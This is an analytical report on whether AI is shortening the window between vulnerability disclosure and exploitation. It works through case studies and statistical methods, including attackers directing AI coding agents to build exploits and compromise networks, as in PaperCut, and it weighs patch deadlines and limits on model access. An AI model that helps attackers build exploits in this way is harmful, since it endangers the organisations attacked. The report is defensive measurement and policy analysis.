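A shorter window is evidence that AI has sped up attacks only to the extent that it would be less likely without AI. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has made attackers noticeably faster. They give the recorded window a 90% chance of shrinking if it has and a 70% chance if it hasn't, because zero-days, better detection and slow cases missing from the data can all shorten the recorded window too.

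Imagine 100 situations that match those beliefs:

- AI matters in 30 of them, and the window shrinks in 27 of those.
- AI does not matter in the other 70, and the window shrinks in 49 of those.

The window shrinks in 76 situations, and AI matters in 27 of them, so the probability that AI matters rises from 30% to 27/76, or about 36%. The exact inputs are a matter of judgement, but the rise will be small whenever a shorter window is almost as likely if AI doesn't matter as if it does.

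Three independent trends of the same strength would raise the probability to about 48%, but these charts raise it less because some share sources. The Zero Day Clock and Cogent both take dates from VulnCheck's and CISA's catalogs, so one change in how those catalogs work could move both charts.

Evidence that would be unusual without AI is much more informative. If a result were 60% likely with AI and 15% likely without it, seeing it would raise the same 30% belief to 63%. A log of an AI agent building an exploit can nearly prove that AI was used in one attack, but AI shortened the window only if such attacks came before everyone else's.

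### Attacks with direct evidence of AI

**PaperCut, August and September 2026.** The evidence of AI use is unusually strong because two companies examined the attacker's infrastructure. GreyNoise had tracked the attacker's server since early July because it was being used against devices from several other manufacturers. It found that the attacker's AI agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its timeline of 31 August includes a prompt at 16:04 UTC for the attacker's permission to continue.

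Blackpoint Cyber found progress notes written from an assistant's point of view. One describes the project as "building the material dump requested by user". The notes cover research, testing and repeated attacks, so they show much more than a chatbot writing one piece of code. The server also had software for coordinating agents and saving their memory between sessions.

The attack slowed where the agents were less involved. The attacker gained control of the first victim's whole network at 21:00, a little over two hours after breaking in. The mass attack began at 08:30 the next morning and reached 78 organisations in an hour. But GreyNoise saw the attacker gain control of the whole network at only 12 victims, and it attributes delays of several days to the attacker not following up.

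Nobody knows how long the same attacker would have needed without AI, and the agents' searches for public exploit code may also have helped. The campaign came too late to affect the flaws' recorded time to exploit. The 28 August issue of CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency response team, already linked to reports of zero-day attacks on PaperCut.

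On 11 May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit for a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second check after a password. Google found the exploit and told the vendor, which released a patch.

In this case, the evidence for AI came from the exploit's code. SiliconANGLE reports that the Python script contained an invented severity score, long explanatory comments, detailed help menus and textbook formatting. Google concluded from these signs, with high confidence, that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It ruled out its own model, Gemini.

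The signs are stronger evidence that AI wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to turn it into a tidy script. The type of flaw gives some support to Google's view that AI helped find it. The developer had made a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and language models are good at detecting such errors in logic.

It is unclear whether the exploit ever worked against a victim. The group planned a mass attack, but mistakes in its setup probably interfered. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the company's discovery "may have prevented" the attack. Time to exploit can be measured only if someone used the exploit successfully. In that case, the interval would be negative and would mainly reflect how long the group kept the exploit secret.

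Google Threat Intelligence Group's threat tracker *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a shift to autonomous attacks. The framework that Google described that month, which watches for patches and launches exploits by itself, is the closest match to the mechanism that would shorten the window. Google found it on an attacker's server, so it did not have to infer the framework's existence from the speed of an attack.

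To show that the framework shortened the window for a particular flaw, investigators would need the time of the patch, the time of the framework's first successful attack, and good evidence that nobody else had attacked earlier.

Other well-documented uses of AI could not have shortened the window because they didn't involve exploiting a flaw. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports that Amazon saw no exploitation of FortiGate flaws.

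Cisco Talos found a Chinese-speaking group, UAT-10147, using AI agents to refine and test exploits and to work inside compromised systems. The group had a list of about 170,000 web addresses to attack. But according to the security company Aviatrix, the group's attacks targeted flaws with CVE numbers from 2019, 2021 and 2022, so the attacks came years after disclosure.

### Fast attacks where AI is only an inference

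Google cites a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, CVE-2026-1731, as an example of AI's effect on exploitation. Hacktron's AI agent found the flaw without human help, and it became public in February 2026. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. The groups stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners, among other things.

AI clearly played a part in discovering the flaw, but Greig gives no evidence that any of the six groups used AI. Four days isn't fast enough to suggest that they did, since Metrick and colleagues report two flaws from 2018–19 that attackers exploited within hours of the patch. Six groups in a week is more striking, but a shared exploit could also explain that. The case does show that attackers can quickly make use of a flaw found by AI, whatever tools they have.

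Attackers targeted the two PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell even earlier. PHP's developers scheduled the fix and the disclosure for 14:00 UTC on 21 October 2026. Amazon's report, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), dates the first attempt against Amazon's decoys to 17 October. More attempts followed from about 02:00 on the day of the fix.

The 12 hours and four days in Ezra and Zhang's article therefore describe two different batches of attempts, not the same attempts measured from two starting dates. The patch and the disclosure were released together, so the earliest attempt came four days before both.

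Amazon concluded that the first attempt probably came from a real attacker, because it arrived through an anonymising network while the flaw was still secret, but could not tell how the attacker had learned about the flaw. OffSeq also runs decoys, and its report *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) states that the flaws leaked before the patch. AI might have helped someone turn a leaked hint into code, as Madhavapeddy's agent did, but a person with the leaked details would not have needed AI.

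The early attempts also may not have worked. Two days after the patch, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who called many of the exploits in use "garbage and nonfunctional". Most worked only in laboratory conditions, because ordinary servers place data at unpredictable addresses in memory. The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack and then withdrawn the report.

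*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations of PHP2Shell by 29 October. The security company Dream had already found an attacker's files on 25 October showing that 25 servers had been taken over. PHP2Shell's time to exploit is −4 days if measured to the first attempt but, on this evidence, could be as much as +4 days if measured to the first success.

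Dream's case has more evidence of AI than Amazon's. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and set up an AI-based attack platform called aiscan. The attacker also had a custom exploit with settings for particular firewall versions. Writing such an exploit is skilled work that AI might speed up, but the installed software doesn't show whether AI wrote it. Dated logs of an agent building the exploit after 21 October would be far better evidence.

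### Comparing flaws with readable and unreadable patches

If AI makes patch analysis faster, the effect should be largest where the patch is easy to read. A change to open-source code shows the old and new lines. For many commercial products, an attacker has to reverse-engineer the compiled program, and for some devices the update is encrypted.

Suppose the median n-day delay used to be 20 days for flaws with readable patches and 30 days for the rest. A few years later, the medians are 10 and 27 days. Better scanning, faster reporting and specialisation should shorten both medians by about the same amount, so the three-day fall for flaws without readable patches is an estimate of their combined effect. The other seven days of the ten-day fall for flaws with readable patches could then be due to AI.

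It would be better to divide the flaws by how often an AI model can find them from their patches than by whether the software is open or closed source. Closed-source patches can also be easy to analyze. PaperCut's attacker compared the contents of two commercial installers within about an hour, and the program was written in Java, whose compiled files are fairly easy to turn back into readable code. Researchers would give every patch to the same version of one AI model and record how often it finds the flaw before looking at any attack dates.

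AI will eventually affect the difficult group too. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only with Firefox, but the stronger Mythos Preview did just as well with Windows. As attackers get better models, the delay should fall first for readable patches and later for difficult ones. An analyst who compared only the delays before and after both falls might see that they were equal and wrongly conclude that AI had no effect.

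Some open-source projects, including Firefox, put a fix in their public code before releasing it to users, so the window should start when outsiders can first read the fix. Otherwise, attackers who studied the public code would appear to be using zero-days, and the comparison would leave them out.

Changes in detection can also distort the comparison. WordPress plugins have readable patches, and several companies watch for attacks on them. If those companies improve their monitoring, the measured delay will shrink only in the group with readable patches, as it would if AI were responsible. Analysts would need decoys for both groups and the same monitoring coverage throughout the study period.

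### Looking for a break when models are released

Another approach is to check whether attackers speed up soon after a capable model is released. Open-weight models suit this test best because anyone can run them without the developer's safeguards. If AI is shortening the window, the share of new flaws exploited within a week should rise after the release. Gradual changes, such as growing specialisation, should not cause a sudden rise at that point.

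The small number of flaws seriously limits what these counts can show. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 75 flaws exploited 1–31 days after publication, or about 12 a month. Chance alone would commonly move the monthly count by three or four, enough to hide a 30% rise. Even if the count rose from 75 in the six months before a release to 98 in the six months after it, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve.

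Model releases are also so frequent that almost any change will come soon after one. Analysts should choose the models and the length of the window before they see the data, and repeat the calculation with false release dates, as Mosk did for Project Glasswing. If false dates produce equally large breaks, the break at the real date is weak evidence that the release caused it.

A break in the trend could still come from something other than attackers' use of AI. Defenders use new models too, and disclosures rose sharply after the launch of Mythos Preview. Using the share of flaws exploited within a week would correct for the number of flaws, but not for a change in the kinds of flaws vendors disclose.

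Attackers may adopt a new model slowly, because they have to build tools around it and may not get access until weeks or months after its release. If different groups start using it at different times, AI could have a large effect without causing a visible break in the trend.

### Comparing less skilled and more skilled attackers

AI may help less skilled attackers more than experts, who could already write exploits quickly. If so, less skilled attackers should exploit new flaws sooner, and the gap between them and experts should narrow. For example, if experts still take 3 days but AI cuts less skilled attackers' time from 30 days to 8, the gap shrinks from 27 days to 5.

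The evidence so far is mixed. The FortiGate attacker reached hundreds of firewalls but, according to Insurance Journal (2026), "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks and moved on when defences were stronger. Moses attributes this attacker's advantage to efficiency and scale rather than skill. The PaperCut agents built a working exploit from a patch six months later, but nobody has established how skilled the person directing them was.

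Classifying attackers by skill is the hardest part. Investigators often judge skill by the quality of an exploit or how quickly it appeared. But then a beginner who used AI well would count as an expert, and AI's effect would disappear from the data. Investigators should instead classify groups by what they did before capable models were available, although this excludes every new group.

Public exploit code would also help beginners most, with or without AI, so the comparison should be limited to attacks that came before any working exploit was public. That limit would not exclude attacks that used code sold or shared privately. Experts may also gain more from AI than beginners do, because they know what to ask for and can spot mistakes. If the gap between the two groups stayed the same, AI could have helped both or neither.

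Google's BeyondTrust data have roughly the right form for such a study because they cover six groups and give a date range for when each began. Investigators would also need each group's past record, and they would have to compare the exploits' code to see whether the groups had built them separately or copied one another.

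## Whether the signal would come in time to act

Even if investigators showed that AI was shortening the time from disclosure to exploitation, the finding would be useful as a warning only if it came early enough. A signal's lead time runs from the first day someone can read it to the last day on which acting on it would help, and is negative if the first falls after the second.

### From a new capability to a published number

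Suppose a company releases a model that is much better at turning patches into exploits. Before this can affect the statistics, attackers have to get the model, or one like it, and build tools around it. They then have to exploit a new flaw before anyone else does, because later attacks don't change its time to exploit. Someone has to notice the attack, and a catalog has to list the flaw. Finally, analysts need enough cases to see a change, and they have to publish their findings.

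Attackers can adopt a tool quickly if it is free. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer released ARTEX in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. The FBI issued its overview on 13 November, roughly three months after the earliest misuse it knew of, even though it didn't need to gather statistics first. Adoption takes longer when a company restricts access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

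Attacks that sweep the internet usually reach decoys within hours or days, and CISA takes a few more days to list the exploited flaw. Where Netzer found confirmed exploitation before CISA's listing, the gap was two days for a flaw in the Chromium browser and a week for flaws in both the text editor Notepad++ and the file-sharing product FileZen. Targeted attacks can stay hidden for months or years.

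The table estimates the total delay if a capability becomes available on 1 April and attackers start using it on 1 June. The analyst counts flaws exploited within 31 days of disclosure and waits for a full reporting period in which attackers had the capability throughout.

| Step | Annual report | Half-yearly report | Daily feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers adopt the capability | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
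| The next full reporting period begins | 7 months | 1 month | – |
| Cases accumulate | 12 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| The 31-day window closes and catalogs list the last cases | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Analysts publish | 8 months | half a month | – |
| Total | 30 months | 10.5 months | 4 months |

The eight months allowed for publishing an annual report are based on Mandiant's analysis of 2023 flaws, which came out in October 2024. A report published in spring would shorten the wait by about half a year. Readers could also use the figures for the year attackers adopted the capability, which would come out after 18 months. But those figures would include the five months before the change, so a 30% rise in early exploitation from June onwards would appear as a rise of only 17.5%.

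VulnCheck publishes much faster than Mandiant. It released its figures for the first half of 2026 in July, although its newest counts were still incomplete. The four-month figure for the daily feed applies only to a very large change, because few cases accumulate in one month.

### 2026 as a test

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, the newest full-year timing figures covered 2025, so they could not reflect the new model. Mandiant estimated a mean of −7 days for 2025, and VulnCheck saw little change from 2024.

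On 11 May Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. This direct evidence of what attackers could do came from examining a single exploit rather than from timing data.

VulnCheck's half-year report in July was the first timing data to cover any period after the launch. The median had fallen from 120 days to 80, but the count of early exploitation was flat. Read carefully, the report suggested that nothing large had happened by 30 June, less than three months after the launch, when few attackers could have had a comparable model. The flat count could have been misread as evidence that AI would not speed up attacks.

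On 30 September Google published its count of exploited flaws, which had already passed the total for 2025. That count and the growth of CISA's catalog by October suggested that something had changed over the summer, but a count doesn't measure how soon attackers used the flaws. The only timing evidence in Greig's account is that six groups exploited one flaw in BeyondTrust's software within a week.

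British officials made two statements three weeks apart that seem to conflict. On 3 November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials pointed to the surge in flaws that vendors were finding, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

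The evidence may have taken two months to reach the agency, but the statements probably also describe different things. The comment about exploitation concerned the flood of new flaws, while the later post covered attacks on weaknesses of any age. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

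If that is right, time to exploit could not have shown the rise, because it measures only the time to the first attack on each flaw. It also excludes attacks on an organisation's own mistakes, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected interface between programs, which are among the NCSC's examples of what AI can find in minutes. These mistakes have no CVE, so they have no disclosure date to count from.

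The FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) on 5 December. ("Super intelligence" is the term a Trump administration executive order tells agencies to use for AI; see Skinner (2026), *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) The FBI said the campaigns had begun by October and listed government and law enforcement among the targets. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

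When the FBI issued this warning, VulnCheck's half-yearly figures only went up to June. The 31-day count for the second half of 2026 can't be complete before 31 January 2027, about five months after the start of the rise that the NCSC described.

### How large a change has to be

VulnCheck recorded about 200 early exploitations per half-year. If the cases are independent, chance typically moves such a count by about its square root, or 14. The difference between two half-years typically varies by about 20, because chance affects both counts. Analysts usually want a difference of at least twice that, so a change of less than about 40 flaws, or 20%, is unconvincing. VulnCheck's counts of 196, 194 and roughly 200 are far too close together to show a trend.

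Shorter reporting periods give an earlier answer but can detect only larger changes:

| Reporting period | Expected early exploitations | Smallest convincing difference | As a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| One month | 33 | 16 | 49% |
| Three months | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| Six months | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| One year | 400 | 57 | 14% |

A feed that updates every day would show within a week or two that early exploitation had tripled. An analyst would still need about six months of data to detect a 20% rise, so the feed can't reveal a moderate change much sooner than a half-yearly report.

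Even a real change of 20% could easily go unnoticed. If the true average rose from 200 to 240, the observed difference would fall below 40 about half the time. The average would have to rise by nearly 60, or about 30%, to give a four-in-five chance of seeing a difference of at least 40.

These calculations assume that exploited flaws appear independently of one another, which is often untrue. One attacker may try exploits for many website plugins in the same week, or one company may report a batch of cases together. Garrity mentions a July advisory from the Australian Signals Directorate about a large campaign against website content management systems, the category that supplied a third of VulnCheck's additions in the first half of 2026. If the 200 cases came in 50 groups of four, the smallest convincing difference would double to about 80.

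The most suggestive number in VulnCheck's data is the count of flaws with evidence of exploitation 1–31 days after publication, which rose by 35, from an average of 40 per half-year in 2025 to 75. If the cases were independent, chance would seldom produce a rise of more than about 20. But if they came in clusters of four, that threshold would be about 39, and a rise of 35 would not stand out.

### The floor at zero

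The Zero Day Clock's median had already reached zero days for flaws from 2025, so it had little room to show faster attacks in 2026. Zero is the lowest possible value for n-days, which are flaws first exploited after disclosure. The median can still fall below zero if attackers exploit more than half of the flaws before disclosure, but that would show that they were using more flaws in secret, or for longer, not that they had become faster at studying patches.

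Attackers can still get much faster after the recorded interval reaches zero days. Suppose a vendor discloses a flaw at 01:00, and attackers first exploit it at 21:00. A year later, the vendor discloses another flaw at 01:00, and attackers exploit it two hours later. Both intervals are zero in a record that contains only dates, but a team could have patched during the working day in the first case and would have been asleep in the second.

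Measuring the gap in hours requires exact times for both the disclosure and the attack. Many feeds record midnight UTC when only the date is available, so Bonhomme and Dulaunoy treat a midnight timestamp as covering the whole day. Without that rule, an attack at 15:00 would appear to come 15 hours after disclosure even if the vendor had published the advisory at 14:00.

Another option is to measure breadth, meaning the number of organisations attacked, or of separate groups attacking, within a fixed time after disclosure. If one group attacks five companies on the first day after one disclosure, and 20 groups attack 5,000 companies on the first day after the next, the time to exploit could be three hours in both cases, but breadth would differ. Breadth would also increase if AI helped slower attackers catch up with the fastest group, which would not change the time to exploit.

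The breadth of attacks is hard to measure because one attacker can use hundreds of internet addresses, and a decoy records attempts but not the number of real victims. According to Martin, the NCSC finds current AI attack frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. Sensors might then record fewer attacks even as the real number rose.

### Patch deadlines can change late

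Some decisions are still useful when the evidence arrives late. CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026, about two months after Mythos Preview launched and before VulnCheck published its half-year figures. In its notice, CISA justified the directive by saying that attackers frequently use known exploited flaws and that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch. The claim about AI was a forecast, and the notice didn't cite a measured fall in that time.

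The directive gives agencies 3 to 60 days to fix a flaw, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The deadline depends on whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four criteria, agencies have three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in, CyberScoop reported.

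Officials had discussed a three-day deadline before the directive. SecurityBuzz's *How AI Is Collapsing the Federal Patching Window* links those discussions to Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. It also argues that the old deadlines no longer worked because attackers had exploited about 29% of VulnCheck's 2025 additions on or before the day of publication. That figure is weak support for a shorter deadline, because a deadline that starts at disclosure can't prevent attacks that happened before disclosure.

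A better argument is that a faster fix limits how far attacks spread. Every flaw that meets all four criteria is in the KEV catalog, so someone has already exploited it by the time the three-day deadline applies. Its time to exploit therefore helps little in choosing between a three-day and a two-week deadline. To choose, CISA would need to know how many more organisations attackers typically reach between day 3 and day 14.

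CISA can shorten a patching deadline at any time, and agencies will then patch every later flaw sooner. If CISA had waited until February 2027 for complete half-yearly figures, faster patching would have started about eight months later, but CISA could still have shortened the deadline then.

Organisations need much longer to become capable of meeting a short deadline. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Paubox, an email security company. A BeyondTrust executive quoted by SecurityBuzz says that vulnerability scans still happen monthly, or weekly at best, and in some cases only quarterly. A team that scans monthly can easily take more than three days just to discover that it has a flaw. Keeping a current inventory of systems and automating tests of new patches would help, but teams have to start that work well before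 they need it.

### Access to a model cannot wait for attacks

If a company plans to publish a model's weights, any decision to restrict the model has to come before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, a capability that first appeared in a closed model in April would be freely available between August and November. In the example above, the half-yearly statistic arrives the following February, three to six months after that.

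Faster statistics would not solve this problem. If a model is restricted and attackers have nothing comparable, its effect on attacks can't appear in any data. Once attackers can use the weights freely, the data may show an effect, but nobody can withdraw the weights. Attack statistics could support the decision only if attackers already had a similar model, and restricting the new one would then achieve less.

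ARTEX shows that withdrawing code late achieves little. Its developer removed the code in October, but copies and modified versions kept circulating. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, according to the FBI.

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers has more options after release. It can close an attacker's account or tighten the model's safeguards. Timing statistics are still a poor basis for these decisions, because the company can see misuse in its own logs months before a change in time to exploit becomes detectable.

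The evidence for restricting access before release therefore has to come from tests of what a model can do. These tests may overstate the immediate danger, since writing an exploit is only one part of an attack, but their results are available before release. On 1 December, Britain's NCSC called for action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), basing its call on the progress of frontier models.

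### A measure built for early warning

The catalogs could improve this measure by publishing the date of the first observed exploitation separately from the listing date, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy ask. Analysts could then tell whether vulnerabilities were being exploited sooner or only listed sooner. Separate dates would also make it easier to find errors such as copied publication dates.

Sensor networks are the best source for attack times in hours. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, 873 of the 875 first-hand observations came from Shadowserver's honeypots. Shadowserver and other operators could publish the hour of the first attempt and of the first successful attack. To track changes in these times, they would need to keep a fixed set of honeypots running, because new sensors can change the results even if attackers behave as before.

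The date of the fix is often missing too. CVE records have no dedicated field for the day a fixed version came out, and many only link to a change in the code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found one record whose linked fix was not in any release, so users could not yet install it. In another case, the fixed version had come out 20 days before disclosure, but their system still listed the flaw as unpatched. A draft format from GCVE, a decentralised system for identifying vulnerabilities, lets publishers record separately when the flaw was reported to the vendor, when a fix became available and when exploitation was first observed.

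| Part of the measure | Who could publish it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of first observed exploitation | CISA, VulnCheck and other catalogs | Sources may want to protect victims or investigations |
| Hour of first attempt and first success | Shadowserver, GreyNoise, CrowdSec, VulnCheck, Amazon | Decoys miss targeted attacks and products that are hard to set up |
| Hour when the fix became available | Software vendors and open-source maintainers | A fix can be visible in public code before users can install it |
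| Combined figures with a source for every date | Luxembourg's response centre, which already does this for dates | Vendors and catalogs have to supply the missing times |
| Alarm threshold | A public agency with no security products to sell | The agency has to choose the threshold before seeing the results |

The main figure should cover n-days alone, with the same follow-up window for every flaw. A simple count would be a poor alarm while disclosures are growing so quickly. Suppose there are normally 33 early exploitations a month and the alarm is set at 45. If disclosures grew by 45% and attackers exploited the same share of them, the count would reach about 48 and set off the alarm, even though attackers were no faster. Dividing by all disclosures could hide a real acceleration, because many new flaws that nobody wants to exploit would lower the rate.

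One way around both problems is to calculate the share of n-days exploited within 31 days of disclosure that attackers exploited in the first 24 hours. Flaws that nobody exploits don't affect this share, and neither do extra exploited flaws, unless attackers use them sooner or later than the rest. The measure still needs many cases. With 75 flaws per half-year, a 30% share would have to rise to about 45% before the change was convincing.

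### What a false alarm would cost

A threshold chosen in advance keeps analysts from looking through dozens of charts and reporting the most dramatic one. But the more often they check it, the more likely they are to get a false alarm. If the normal level is 33 cases a month and the threshold is 45, random variation alone would set off the alarm in about one month out of 40, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is roughly one in four.

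Requiring two months in a row above the threshold cuts the chance of a false alarm to less than 1% a year, but it delays the alarm by another month and makes it less sensitive. If early exploitation doubled, both months would almost certainly exceed the threshold, but after a 30% rise, any given pair of months would do so only about one time in six. If cases were clustered, the threshold would have to be higher, and the alarm would miss even more of the moderate changes.

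How much evidence an organisation needs before acting on the signal depends on what action it would take. Suppose it loses *C* by acting needlessly and *L* by failing to act during a real acceleration. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real acceleration exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *L* is nine times as large as *C*, the threshold is 10%, so waiting for strong proof would be a mistake.

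A false alarm about patch deadlines can do fairly little harm if the urgent category is narrow. Paubox reports that at one large federal agency CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Rushed patches can still break important systems, and staff who have worked through several weekends because of false alarms are likely to take the next alarm less seriously. An agency could limit this damage by giving each emergency deadline rule an end date and extending the rule only if the evidence held up.

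Restricting a model in response to a false alarm could do more harm, because defenders would lose access too. Garrity argues that advanced models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The companies in Project Glasswing disclosed far more flaws after they got Mythos Preview, so a needless restriction could leave many flaws unpatched. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did, avoids some of that harm while developers test the model and decide whether to release it more widely.
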